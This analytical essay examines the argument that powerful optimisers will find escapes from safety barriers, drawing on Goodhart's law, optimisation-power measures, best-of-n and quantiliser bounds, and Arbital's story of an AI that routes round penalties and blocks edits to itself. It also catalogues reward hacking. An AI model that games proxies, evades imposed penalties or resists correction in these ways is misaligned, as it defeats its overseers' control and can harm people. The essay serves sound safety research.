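# Does a powerful optimiser find every feasible escape? What the argument from optimisation pressure establishes

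## The claim and the terms it uses

According to the argument from optimisation pressure, a strong enough search for high-scoring options will find and exploit any gap in a rule meant to exclude some of those options, so a good but imperfect rule will fail. Economists and tax lawyers know versions of this argument from watching firms respond to regulation. In the theory of agents and in AI safety, it has become a standard reply to proposals to make a powerful system safe by forbidding it from doing certain things.

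### A tax and the firms that respond to it

An imaginary tax can illustrate most of the terms. A country charges every firm with fifty or more employees £100,000 a year, because its legislature wants large businesses to help pay for the roads they wear out. A haulage company with eighty staff splits into two companies of forty, with the same owner, yard and lorries, so that neither has to pay the tax.

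The haulage company is an optimiser, meaning a process that pushes outcomes toward those ranking higher on some ordering. An optimiser need not be a mind. In *Optimization* (2008), an early statement of this usage, Eliezer Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimiser because it retains the chance mutations that work and so accumulates improvements without planning. An optimiser's objective is the score or ordering by which it selects, here profit after tax. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures an optimiser's optimisation power by how small a target it hits among all the possible outcomes. Optimisation pressure is the amount of selection applied, such as the number of schemes the company's accountants compare.

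The tax is a barrier, meaning any rule, penalty, physical limit or filter that someone sets up to exclude some outcomes. Splitting the company is an escape, meaning an option that scores well on the objective while defeating the barrier's purpose. Because the definition depends on the barrier's purpose, an escape can be legal, as this one is. An escape must also score well on the objective, so a scheme that saved the tax but cost £120,000 in extra paperwork would not be an escape for this company.

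A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. "Hire up to forty-nine, then register a new company" is a policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for the behaviour of a trained neural network. It points out that a policy may plan explicitly, like a chess program working through a tree of moves, or may act at once from learned habit. A policy can therefore include an escape without searching for it when it acts, because the search took place during training.

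A proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what its designers want. For example, a tax office that wants honest returns but cannot observe honesty might pay its inspectors by the number of audits they close. Inspectors paid this way soon prefer auditing corner shops to auditing multinationals, because a small shop's audit is quicker to close. In a household example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a robot whose owner wants a clean house, but whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, might hide things under the tables.

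The inspectors illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even if a proxy and the true value correlate in ordinary data, the policy with the highest expected proxy may not have the highest expected value. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four variants of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished, and all four can occur in the audit office. Promoting the inspectors with the highest counts partly rewards luck (regressional). An inspector who closes forty audits a week is outside the range in which a high count meant hard work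 (extremal). A quota does not make a lazy inspector diligent, even if diligent inspectors used to close more audits (causal). Somebody who knows how the bonus works will file one audit as three (adversarial). The first three variants involve nobody looking for a gap, so a proxy can fail without any search for escapes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes settings in which hard optimisation of a proxy stays useful, others in which it becomes useless and others in which it does harm, depending on how often the proxy has extreme errors compared with how often the real goal has extreme values.

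### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the claim is that more optimisation pressure makes a search more likely to find unintended options. This holds even for a search that draws candidates at random. Suppose one candidate in a million is an escape. A search that compares a thousand candidates has about a 0.1% chance of including an escape. At a million candidates the chance is 63%, and at ten million it is above 99.99%. In general, if each draw is an escape with probability ε, then k independent draws include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Escapes score well by definition, so a search that finds one will tend to keep it.

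There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, but it is one-sided, because few people write up a training run in which nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their builders, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. The collection cannot give a rate, but it leaves little doubt that such surprises happen across many kinds of machine learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a reason to expect more of them as optimisation pressure rises. Early in training, outputs that score well are mostly good ones. Stronger optimisation then moves a model toward kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where the score mostly tracks superficial signs of quality.

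In its strong form, the claim is that a powerful enough optimiser finds any feasible escape. The security writer Bruce Schneier comes close to it in *Hacking the Tax Code*: "Any good ML [machine learning] system will naturally find and exploit hacks". Schneier's reason is that the rules are the only constraints such a system has. *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), also by Schneier, makes the same prediction and mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the back. This example shows one optimiser finding one loophole in a small world, so it supports a much weaker claim than the prediction.

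Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the claim more carefully in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They reconstruct an argument that extreme optimisation of almost any goal would end in human extinction. One of its premises is that restrictions on an agent will "by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent", because there are so many ways round them. They take no side on whether the argument is sound. They also separate a claim about the limit of extreme optimisation from a claim about how much optimisation it takes to get there, and they allow that the limit may be unattainable.

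The formula for random draws shows how easy it is to mistake the weak form for the strong one. If ε is above zero, the probability approaches one as k grows without limit. But k is finite in any real search, and a good barrier may make ε zero, or so small that no search anyone could run would make up for it.

Taken literally, the strong form is also more than its users need. The haulage company needs to find only one way of avoiding the tax. The version that matters in practice is that a powerful enough optimiser finds at least one feasible escape if any exist.

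### What "feasible" means

Even that version depends heavily on what "feasible" means. If a feasible escape is one that this optimiser can find, the strong claim is true by definition, so nobody could learn from it whether a particular barrier will hold.

If "feasible" means physically possible, the claim is substantive and might be false. On a reasonable version of this reading, an option is feasible if physics, the available resources and the optimiser's channels of action all permit it, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Channels matter because an intelligent system with no means of acting has no feasible options. Bengio and colleagues, who call the extent of an agent's possible actions its affordances, give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome.

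On this reading, a feasible escape can be extremely hard to find. For example, a door might open to a password of twenty random lower-case letters. Typing the right password takes a few seconds and a working keyboard, so the escape is feasible. But there are about 2 × 10^28 candidates, and a machine trying a billion of them a second would take about 630 billion years to try them all. The machine can't tell from a wrong guess whether it was close. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes the general case as a "computationally inaccessible peak" in a perfectly flat valley, where an advanced agent might do no better than a human. In the tax problem, by contrast, accountants who find a scheme that saves half the money can use it to work out where to look for one that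 saves the rest.

A defender of the strong claim may answer that an optimiser defeated by the password was not powerful enough. That only moves the trouble to another word. If "powerful enough" means "as powerful as it takes", the claim is once more safe and empty. A commenter on *Optimization* made the point in passing: leave out the cost in time and resources, and the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which will find anything on a finite list. Two different statements are in play:

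- For every feasible escape, there is some level of power that would find it.
- There is some attainable level of power that would find every feasible escape.

The first claim is easy to establish. A critic of barriers needs something like the second, or at least its one-escape version, and most of the dispute is over the word "attainable". People can easily swap one claim for the other in conversation. Someone proposes a barrier, and a critic replies that a truly powerful optimiser would get round it. When asked how anyone could know that, the critic says that otherwise the optimiser would not be truly powerful.

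### From a gap to a disaster

An optimiser does no damage just by finding an escape. The full argument has four steps: an escape must exist (existence), the search must reach it (reach), the process must choose it (choice), and the result must be bad enough to matter (harm). In the haulage company's case, any one of these steps can fail while the other three hold.

| Step that fails | What happens |
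|---|---|
| Existence | The law counts companies with the same owner as one firm, and every other way of getting under fifty staff costs more than it saves. The accountants are excellent and the owner would take any scheme they brought, but there is nothing to bring. |
| Reach | Splitting the company works, but only through a clause in an old partnership statute that no adviser has ever read alongside the new tax. |
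| Choice | The accountants find the clause and write to the owner, who would sooner pay for the roads and puts the letter in a drawer. |
| Harm | The company splits and saves its £100,000. It is the only firm in the country in a position to do so, and the roads get mended anyway. |

The steps form a chain, so the overall probability is the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps. Four steps at 90% give about 66%. If one of them is 50% instead, the total is about 36%. More pressure acts most directly on reach. It does not create holes in a fixed set of options, though an optimiser that gains new tools along with its power may have more options. Whether pressure affects choice is a separate question, and much of the disagreement is about it.

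An imperfect objective is not enough to establish harm, so a claim of harm also needs its own support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with far less information leaves people better off than they are now.

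### Uses and objections

People most often use the argument to reject lists of prohibitions. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named after the tendency of a search to move to the most similar open option when one is blocked. It recommends having AI systems work within a set of approved strategies instead of within everything that nobody has yet banned. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* starts from the same worry but recommends building the system so that it doesn't want to break the rules. One reply to that essay objected that the reasoning holds only for a particular kind of maximiser and a particular kind of safeguard. A designer could, for instance, have the system disbelieve any calculated payoff above some threshold and ask a human about it.

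A second use of the argument is to cast doubt on confinement, meaning any plan to keep a system safe by shutting it in. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* warns that a search may cover classes of strategy that the designers never imagined, and adds that even designers who had closed off every escape could hardly be confident that they had. This last point is about what designers can know, and it would hold even if no escape were possible, so it does not depend on the strong form.

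The same entry then calls for systems that do not search for escapes at all. Walls remain as a fallback, much as a nuclear power station has a containment shell although nobody plans for the core to melt. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to build such systems. Designers can align a system well enough in some domain that they would not mind its searches succeeding, or they can keep it from searching in that domain. Arbital describes how to do this as a major open problem.

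Critics have raised two kinds of objection to the argument. The first is that every real optimiser has limited time, computing power, information and access, so getting past an imperfect barrier can still require more than the optimiser has. The second is that many systems do not search for escapes, so knowing that an escape exists, even an easy one, is little help in predicting whether a given system will ever take it.

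## Measuring optimisation power and pressure

Both objections are about how much an optimiser can do, and so far "powerful enough" has had no number. *Measuring Optimization Power* provides one. The number is easy to calculate in small cases, but it helps less with barriers than it first appears to.

### Counting the outcomes at least as good

The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and the optimiser's ranking of them. Take the outcome that the optimiser reached and count every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one. Divide by the number of outcomes in the whole set, then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

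OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an optimiser that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the optimiser scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. A score of 10 bits means that share is about one in a thousand, 20 bits about one in a million, and 30 bits about one in a billion.

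Counting works badly when some outcomes are much likelier than others, and it doesn't work at all when there are infinitely many. The usual remedy is a base distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes before any optimisation. The formula becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the base distribution. Two bits now means that there was a one-in-four chance of things going at least this well anyway. *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to the subject from 2023, works through three coin flips where more heads is better. Three heads has a probability of 1/8, so it scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because half of all the possible sequences contain at least two.

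Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that an optimiser was at work, because the result would be surprising without one. One reader replied that this repeats a familiar mistake about statistical significance. Suppose any optimiser in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser being present, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 times.

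### What the score leaves out

If somebody adds eight terrible outcomes to the list of eight, the second-best outcome is in the top two of sixteen and scores 3 bits instead of 2, although the optimiser has done nothing more. A base distribution prevents this particular trick by giving almost no weight to outcomes that were never going to happen, but somebody has to choose that distribution.

*Draft* gives the example of space probes landing on a planet covered in fog. Most of them end up clustered together, far from where they landed, because the surface is full of craters and the probes roll to the bottom. Mission controllers who expected each probe to stay put would credit the landscape with many bits of optimisation, while controllers with a map of the craters would credit it with almost none, because they would have predicted the result. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*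 made a similar point with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out the right default distribution is the whole problem. Another commenter replied that the score is meant to be relative to somebody's expectations. That is a fair defence if the aim is to detect optimisers, but it is less useful to the owner of a barrier, because whether the barrier holds depends on what the optimiser knows rather than on what would surprise an onlooker.

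A small target in a huge space can also be easy to hit. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, gives the example of evolution finding useful proteins. Evolution starts from proteins that already work, and working proteins tend to resemble each other. The ones behind red and green colour vision, for instance, are about 96% similar. Creationists who calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found one, are calculating the odds of drawing one at random. The size of the space matters much less than whether a search can reach the target through small improvements.

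The score also leaves out how much better the outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion from 2012, opens by objecting that a plan might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human plan but only slightly better. Nobody need fear an AI for finding such a plan. One reply was that this is a fact about the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first bit guarantees a value of at least 0.99, and the next hundred bits together can add at most 0.01. The reply is correct, but it means that a count of bits can't establish the fourth step in the argument, harm.

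An obvious fix is to use utilities, numbers that give the size of each improvement as well as its direction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two ways of doing this and concludes that neither is satisfactory. The difficulty is that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a sensible measure must give the same result whichever scale one picks.

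The first attempt measures every outcome's utility from the worst outcome, then calculates what fraction of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best contributes 3 of the total of 6, so reaching it scores 1 bit. If we add an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening, the best outcome contributes 1,003 of 4,006 when measured from the new worst outcome. The score rises to almost 2 bits, even though nothing about the optimiser or its situation has changed.

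The second attempt, by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of utility makes an outcome twice as likely. Maximising expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a code built on those probabilities. But because each bit corresponds to one unit of utility, doubling all the utility numbers also doubles the optimiser's measured power. Some commenters thought no repair was necessary, because a process that only moves towards better outcomes needs just a ranking of them, and an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another only when it must choose between gambles.

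### Power and pressure

The most persistent objection is that the formula ignores trials, time and money, so exhaustive search gets the maximum score on any finite list. In *How to measure optimisation power*, the opening poster defended the formula by applying the score to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. An exhaustive search that runs out of time then achieves nothing and scores about zero. This answers the objection, but the score then describes one system on one problem with one deadline, whereas "power" suggests an ability that the system could use on other problems.

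Another commenter in that discussion compared two puzzles. One is to find the missing number in a sum, and the other is to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. The puzzles can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and a solution to either then scores the same number of bits. But subtraction solves the first immediately, while no known method solves the second quickly for every formula.

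Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, saying that effort is a separate quantity that the formula was never meant to capture. A later commenter there distinguished power from pressure. Power is what an observer can measure from the outcome without knowing how the search worked. Pressure is the work put into the search, such as the number of training rounds multiplied by the resources each one uses. How much power a given amount of pressure produces depends heavily on the search method.

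A lock with thirty switches illustrates the difference. Each switch is either up or down, and exactly one of the 2^30 settings (about 1.07 billion) opens the lock. Suppose first that a display shows how many switches are set correctly. Someone could start with all thirty down and flip each switch in turn, leaving it up if the number rises and putting it back down if the number falls. This opens the lock after at most 31 tries, and a cleverer method would need fewer.

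Without the display, a wrong setting gives no clue, so the only method is to work through the settings, which takes about 537 million tries on average. At one try a second, the lock with the display takes half a minute to open and the one without it takes seventeen years. Both successes count as 30 bits, because in both cases one outcome in 2^30 was good enough. A third person who has the setting written down and needs only one try also achieves 30 bits.

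Some locks fall in between. If the switches come in three groups of ten, and each group clicks when it is right, solving the groups one at a time takes about 1,500 tries on average. Most real barriers are probably in this middle region. The haulage company's accountants have something close to the display, since they have a figure for the tax each scheme would save.

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, propose a number that does tell the locks apart. They define the difficulty of a problem as the smallest possible value of

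(length of the program in bits) + log₂ (running time of the program)

over all programs that solve it. A program must also output a proof that its answer is the best one. Without that condition every problem would be easy, because some very short program prints the right answer without having worked anything out. For the problem of maximising 3x² + x between −1 and 1, they sketch a proof in ten short lines that the answer is 1, so the problem is an easy one.

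The two terms trade off. A solver with no information about N options can search them all, which adds about log₂ N to the difficulty through running time. A solver with the answer built in runs almost at once, but storing a typical answer takes about log₂ N bits of program. The slip of paper and the seventeen-year search therefore have about the same difficulty, 30 bits each plus a constant. The difficulty for the lock with the display is about 5 bits, the logarithm of 31. The comparison is loose, because Alpcan and colleagues assume a solver that can read the objective, while a person at a lock can only test settings. They note that their measure does not account for parallel computing and that they have no practical way to calculate it. The measure therefore clarifies what "hard to find" means, but the owner of a barrier cannot use it to work out how hard the barrier is to get round.

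### What picking the best of n cannot do

Pressure does come with a guarantee for the simplest kind of search, best-of-n selection. The optimiser draws n independent candidates from the base distribution, scores them and keeps the top one. Developers often use this method with language models. One model writes n answers, and a second model, trained to predict quality, picks one.

Suppose an escape has probability ε under the base distribution. Best-of-n can return an escape only if at least one of the n candidates is an escape, and the chance of that is at most n × ε. So best-of-n can make an event at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, however highly the event scores.

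*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities, from which the same bound follows. Let F be the chance that a random answer scores no higher than a particular answer y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Assuming no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F^n − G^n. F − G is the base probability of y, and because F and G lie between 0 and 1, F^n − G^n is at most n(F − G). A table of bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) leads to the same factor of n when its most pessimistic measure of distance between distributions is taken to the limit.

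If an escape is as rare as the right setting of the lock (ε = 2^−30) and n is 2^20, or about a million, the chance of getting the escape is at most 2^−10, or about 0.1%. The winning answer will typically have about 20 bits of optimisation power, so the optimiser is strong by the usual measure but will almost always miss the escape. It would need about 744 million candidates for an even chance. Doubling n doubles the upper limit on the escape's probability but adds only about one bit of optimisation power.

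A factor of n can still do a lot of damage when what it multiplies is common. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this to errors in the scoring model. Selection can favour the answers with the largest scoring errors, which multiplies the model's average squared error by up to n. Their bound on the loss of true quality contains a term that grows with the square root of n, and they construct cases where the loss grows at that rate. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that a well-chosen n is optimal when performance is measured by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, though too large an n still does harm by that measure.

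### Quantilisers and KL limits

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser is an agent designed around this kind of ceiling. It ranks actions by expected score, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen. An escape with base probability ε therefore has probability at most ε/q.

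*New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the result in terms of costs. A quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of its base distribution has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. The base distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. MIRI's example is a system meant to cure cancer, which could cut cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. A maximiser with a badly written objective might do this, but a quantiliser probably wouldn't, because hardly any human would.

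A quantiliser always lands in the top fraction q, so it always achieves at least log₂(1/q) bits. With q = 2^−20, it achieves at least 20 bits, and its chance of taking the 2^−30 escape is at most 0.1%, as for best-of-n. A different optimiser could achieve the same 20 bits by taking an escape every time, if that escape ranks at the 20-bit point. Two optimisers with the same number of bits can therefore pose very different risks to the owner of the barrier.

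As Beirami and colleagues describe, many methods for tuning language models set another limit by penalising the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the tuned model and the original. This divergence is the natural logarithm of an output's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original, averaged over the outputs that the tuned model produces. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits, and is zero when the two models are identical.

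A policy limited to 5 nats of KL divergence (about 7 bits) can still make a rare escape much more likely, because KL divergence is an average and one event can account for nearly all of it. Suppose the policy raises the escape's probability from 2^−30 to 27% and scales down everything else in proportion. The escape is then 288 million times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 19.5, which adds about 5.2 to the average because the escape happens 27% of the time. The other outputs become slightly less likely and subtract about 0.2, so the total is 5 nats. If the escape were a billion times rarer to begin with, a policy within the same limit could still give it a probability of 13%.

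The exact solution to the penalised problem can be such a policy without anyone designing it. It multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the other outputs all score about the same and the escape scores roughly 20β higher, the escape reaches its 27% probability. Huang and colleagues note more generally that the ratio of new to old probability under a KL penalty can be exponentially large.

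Best-of-n is much better behaved within the same KL allowance. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many earlier papers had given as the exact value. Picking the best of 403 samples therefore produces a KL divergence of at most about 5 nats.

| Limit on the optimiser | Highest possible chance of an escape with base probability 2^−30 |
|---|---|
| Quantiliser, top hundredth | 1 in 10.7 million |
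| Best of 403 samples (KL at most about 5 nats) | 1 in 2.7 million |
| Best of 2^20 samples | 1 in 1,024 |
| Any policy with KL of at most 5 nats | about 27% |

So a KL figure alone does not rule out an escape. In the other three rows, the escape is ruled out by a cap on how much more likely any single event can become.

### What the bounds assume

Each of these ceilings is a multiple of the escape's base probability, so using them requires knowing that probability. If it is really 2^−12 rather than 2^−30, best of a million will almost certainly include the escape. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe, but then asks where a trusted heap would come from. It also warns that adjusting q to improve performance also adds risk, possibly until there is a sudden failure.

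Checking a probability of 2^−30 by plain sampling would take billions of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which needs fewer. The researchers sample from a second model that produces the harmful outputs more readily, then weight each result by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method can estimate the probability of rare harms that someone knows how to recognise, but it helps less with an escape that nobody has thought of.

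According to *when to use quantilization*, the guarantee suits cases where an action can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better, and where the people who supplied the base distribution seldom do serious hidden harm themselves. In those cases no strategy has a better worst case than quantilization, because all the hidden harm may lie in whichever action another strategy heavily favours. If the hidden part of the value could be hugely good or hugely bad, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Ordinary maximising may be the better choice if hidden losses are small and bounded.

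Best-of-n also draws its candidates independently from one fixed distribution, whereas a search that learns as it goes uses earlier results to choose later candidates. In the example of the lock with the display, each reading guided the next try, so 31 tries raised the chance of finding the right setting from 2^−30 to certainty. Thirty-one independent draws could have raised it at most 31-fold. Training is similar because each round starts from what the last one kept, and the increases from successive rounds can multiply.

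The same multiplication weakens the bound for a quantiliser that chooses one step at a time. With q = 0.1, each step can make an action ten times as likely, so ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. That is more than 2^30, so the bound no longer limits the probability of the escape. Choosing a whole plan at once would keep the factor at ten, but it would require a base distribution over whole plans. MIRI's summary acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to build quantilisers when it improves itself or makes new agents. MIRI's partial answer is that handing the job to a maximiser might be so unusual under the base distribution that a quantiliser would rarely do it.

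Repeated use also raises the chance of an escape. If the chance is 0.1% per use, the chance of at least one escape in 1,024 uses can be as high as 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes this point about deployed language models, which people use so much that even rare unsafe behaviour is bound to occur.

### What "powerful" can mean

Someone who has just opened the lock with the display has achieved 30 bits of optimisation. If they get another 31 tries on a new lock with no display, their chance of opening it is about one in 35 million, because their earlier success depended on the display rather than on a general ability to open locks.

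In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, rather than as a number of bits in some arbitrary domain, so both the resources used and the range of domains matter. Past success is evidence about a new target only when the new target resembles the old ones. Gyges discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which any two search algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If new problems were drawn at random from that collection, even a perfect record would be no evidence of success on the next one. Gyges argues that the problems people care about aren't drawn this way, because they have a lot of structure in common. For example, accountants who have found loopholes in nine tax codes will probably find one in a tenth.

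A critic of barriers can therefore call an optimiser "powerful" because of what it has achieved, measured in bits, or because of the number of tries or the computing time available to it. Neither measure is enough to show that a particular barrier will fail. The critic also has to say how likely the escape was at the start and how much a near miss helps the search. Without that information, the critic can't conclude that a 40-bit optimiser will get through a 30-bit barrier, because the two numbers may be based on different sets of outcomes.

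## The case that strong search gets round partial barriers

A critic who says a barrier will fail needs a reason to think that an escape exists and that a search would find it. Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital entry, tries to give such a reason for a whole class of barriers. It starts with a story about an AI whose objective is human happiness.

### The AI that had to make people happy

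At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Its programmers are pleased and give it more computing power. It now understands the world well enough to think of giving people heroin, and starts planning to. The programmers notice in time and take 100 points off the score of any event in which the AI administers heroin. Then the AI gets a little smarter and thinks of more options, and the same thing happens again.

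| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving people cocaine |
| Giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a new drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing psychoactive drugs of any kind on people | Building a separate machine to give people heroin |
| Letting any machine force heroin on people | Paying humans to do it |
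| Giving people happiness drugs without their consent, whoever does it | Running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily |
| Persuading people to take drugs | Helping landladies take out the rubbish |

All seems well after the last patch, but the AI keeps getting smarter until it can block any edit to itself. It then finds a plan that no penalty covers, which is to alter people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies so that they stay happy.

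Let U be the objective and X the highest-scoring option that the AI can think of. The programmers dislike X, so they subtract a penalty P that covers X and whatever else they have thought of. The AI now picks X′, the option that scores highest on U − P. Yudkowsky claims that X′ will often be very similar to X, with just enough changed to avoid the penalty. For example, if the penalty's wording covers heroin but not cocaine, the AI can still choose cocaine, which scores well for the same reason heroin did.

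Suppose an AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and telling jokes at 10. A 100-point penalty on heroin lowers its score to −10, so the AI chooses cocaine. If the programmers penalise cocaine too, the AI tells jokes, but only until it thinks of an unlisted drug that scores 85. For a system that always takes the top-scoring option, the penalty fails if it omits even one bad option that scores above the best acceptable one. The AI also gains more options as it improves, so a test it passed last month is evidence only about the options it had then. The penalty must also be large enough, because an AI that could gain 250 points from heroin would still choose it after losing 100.

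The entry's own evidence comes from human law, where people who lose a profitable scheme to a new rule often move to one that barely complies, as the haulage company did. There is also the case of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who used a program called Eurisko to design a fleet for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each side to hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Lenat and Eurisko used warships for this, so that a damaged ship at the front could swap places with a fresh one. For 1982 the organisers made swapping slower. By Lenat's account, their changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet. Both tricks get damaged ships out of the line, so the second is a neighbour of the first.

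### When the argument applies

One of Yudkowsky's three preconditions for the argument is that the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which blocking one option leaves similar options that meet the same criterion. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument is therefore a reason not to build that kind of AI.

Another is that the domain is rich, meaning its options are too many or too poorly understood for anyone to list and check. Noughts and crosses, as a purely logical game, is not rich. If a player's objective penalises the centre square, we can look at the other eight and see that none does the same job. Outside such games, somebody who rules out heroin will very probably have missed some other chemical or trick that works about as well.

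The remaining precondition is that the designers have no exact specification of what they value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for people to identify the best moves with certainty, but checkmate has an exact definition, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. Yudkowsky does allow for an exception, in which a primitive chess program might keep moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If its programmers forbade that, it might well start moving the queen to the left-hand edge, because the patch would not fix its poor method of judging moves, even though the definition of winning is exact.

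The happiness story depends heavily on the missing specification. To a person, "poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. Arbital argues that the boundary around what people value is also complicated. If programmers could convey that boundary completely, they would need only one instruction, to pursue happiness but not in any low-value way. Since they can't, a few patches or a set of labelled examples will probably leave some of the boundary uncovered.

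This argument looks weaker than it once did, because language models now use words like "poisonous" much as people do, although nobody gave them a definition. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replies in a footnote that a superintelligence would understand such things perfectly well, and that the problem is what it would prefer. That may be right, but the complicated boundary of "poisonous" does not support a claim about what the AI would choose.

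### Options that nobody can foresee

A related idea is that an agent can be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that people cannot hold all of its options in mind and so can't work out in advance what it might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves.

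The agent may just be searching among options that people find hard to think about, so it need not be cleverer than they are overall. This would explain many of the surprises that Dharna and colleagues collected.

A stronger kind of uncontainability arises when the agent knows facts that we don't. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works.

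The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even setting aside whether it would obey, because people would be giving it orders about choices they could not have imagined.

A small enough domain can contain even a very clever agent. For example, the best possible player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital points out that every real game takes place in a much larger world. A player who could act outside the game might pay a bystander to punch the opponent.

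The air conditioner is good evidence that people overlook options, but not that there is always an option to overlook. If someone had shown the eleventh-century householder sketches of an air conditioner and a perpetual-motion machine, the householder could not have told which would work. Ignorance of one subject also doesn't put everything else in doubt. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents turns lead into gold, however clever the chemist. Uncontainability is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have listed every escape in a rich domain, but anyone who claims that a particular barrier has a gap still has to give some evidence for it.

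### Trouble without an enemy

Computer security has a tradition of looking for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. A friend was surprised that the company would post live ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post them to any address written on the card.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, argues that the essential problem is selection for unusual outcomes, whether or not an enemy is doing the selecting, because it pushes a program into states that its designer never imagined. It takes the example of a program with a one-kilobyte input, which has about 10^2400 possible values, of which 10^100 make the program misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit a bad one before the end of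 the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one anyway. The dialogue concedes that if a program has no bad states, it doesn't matter how clever the attacker is.

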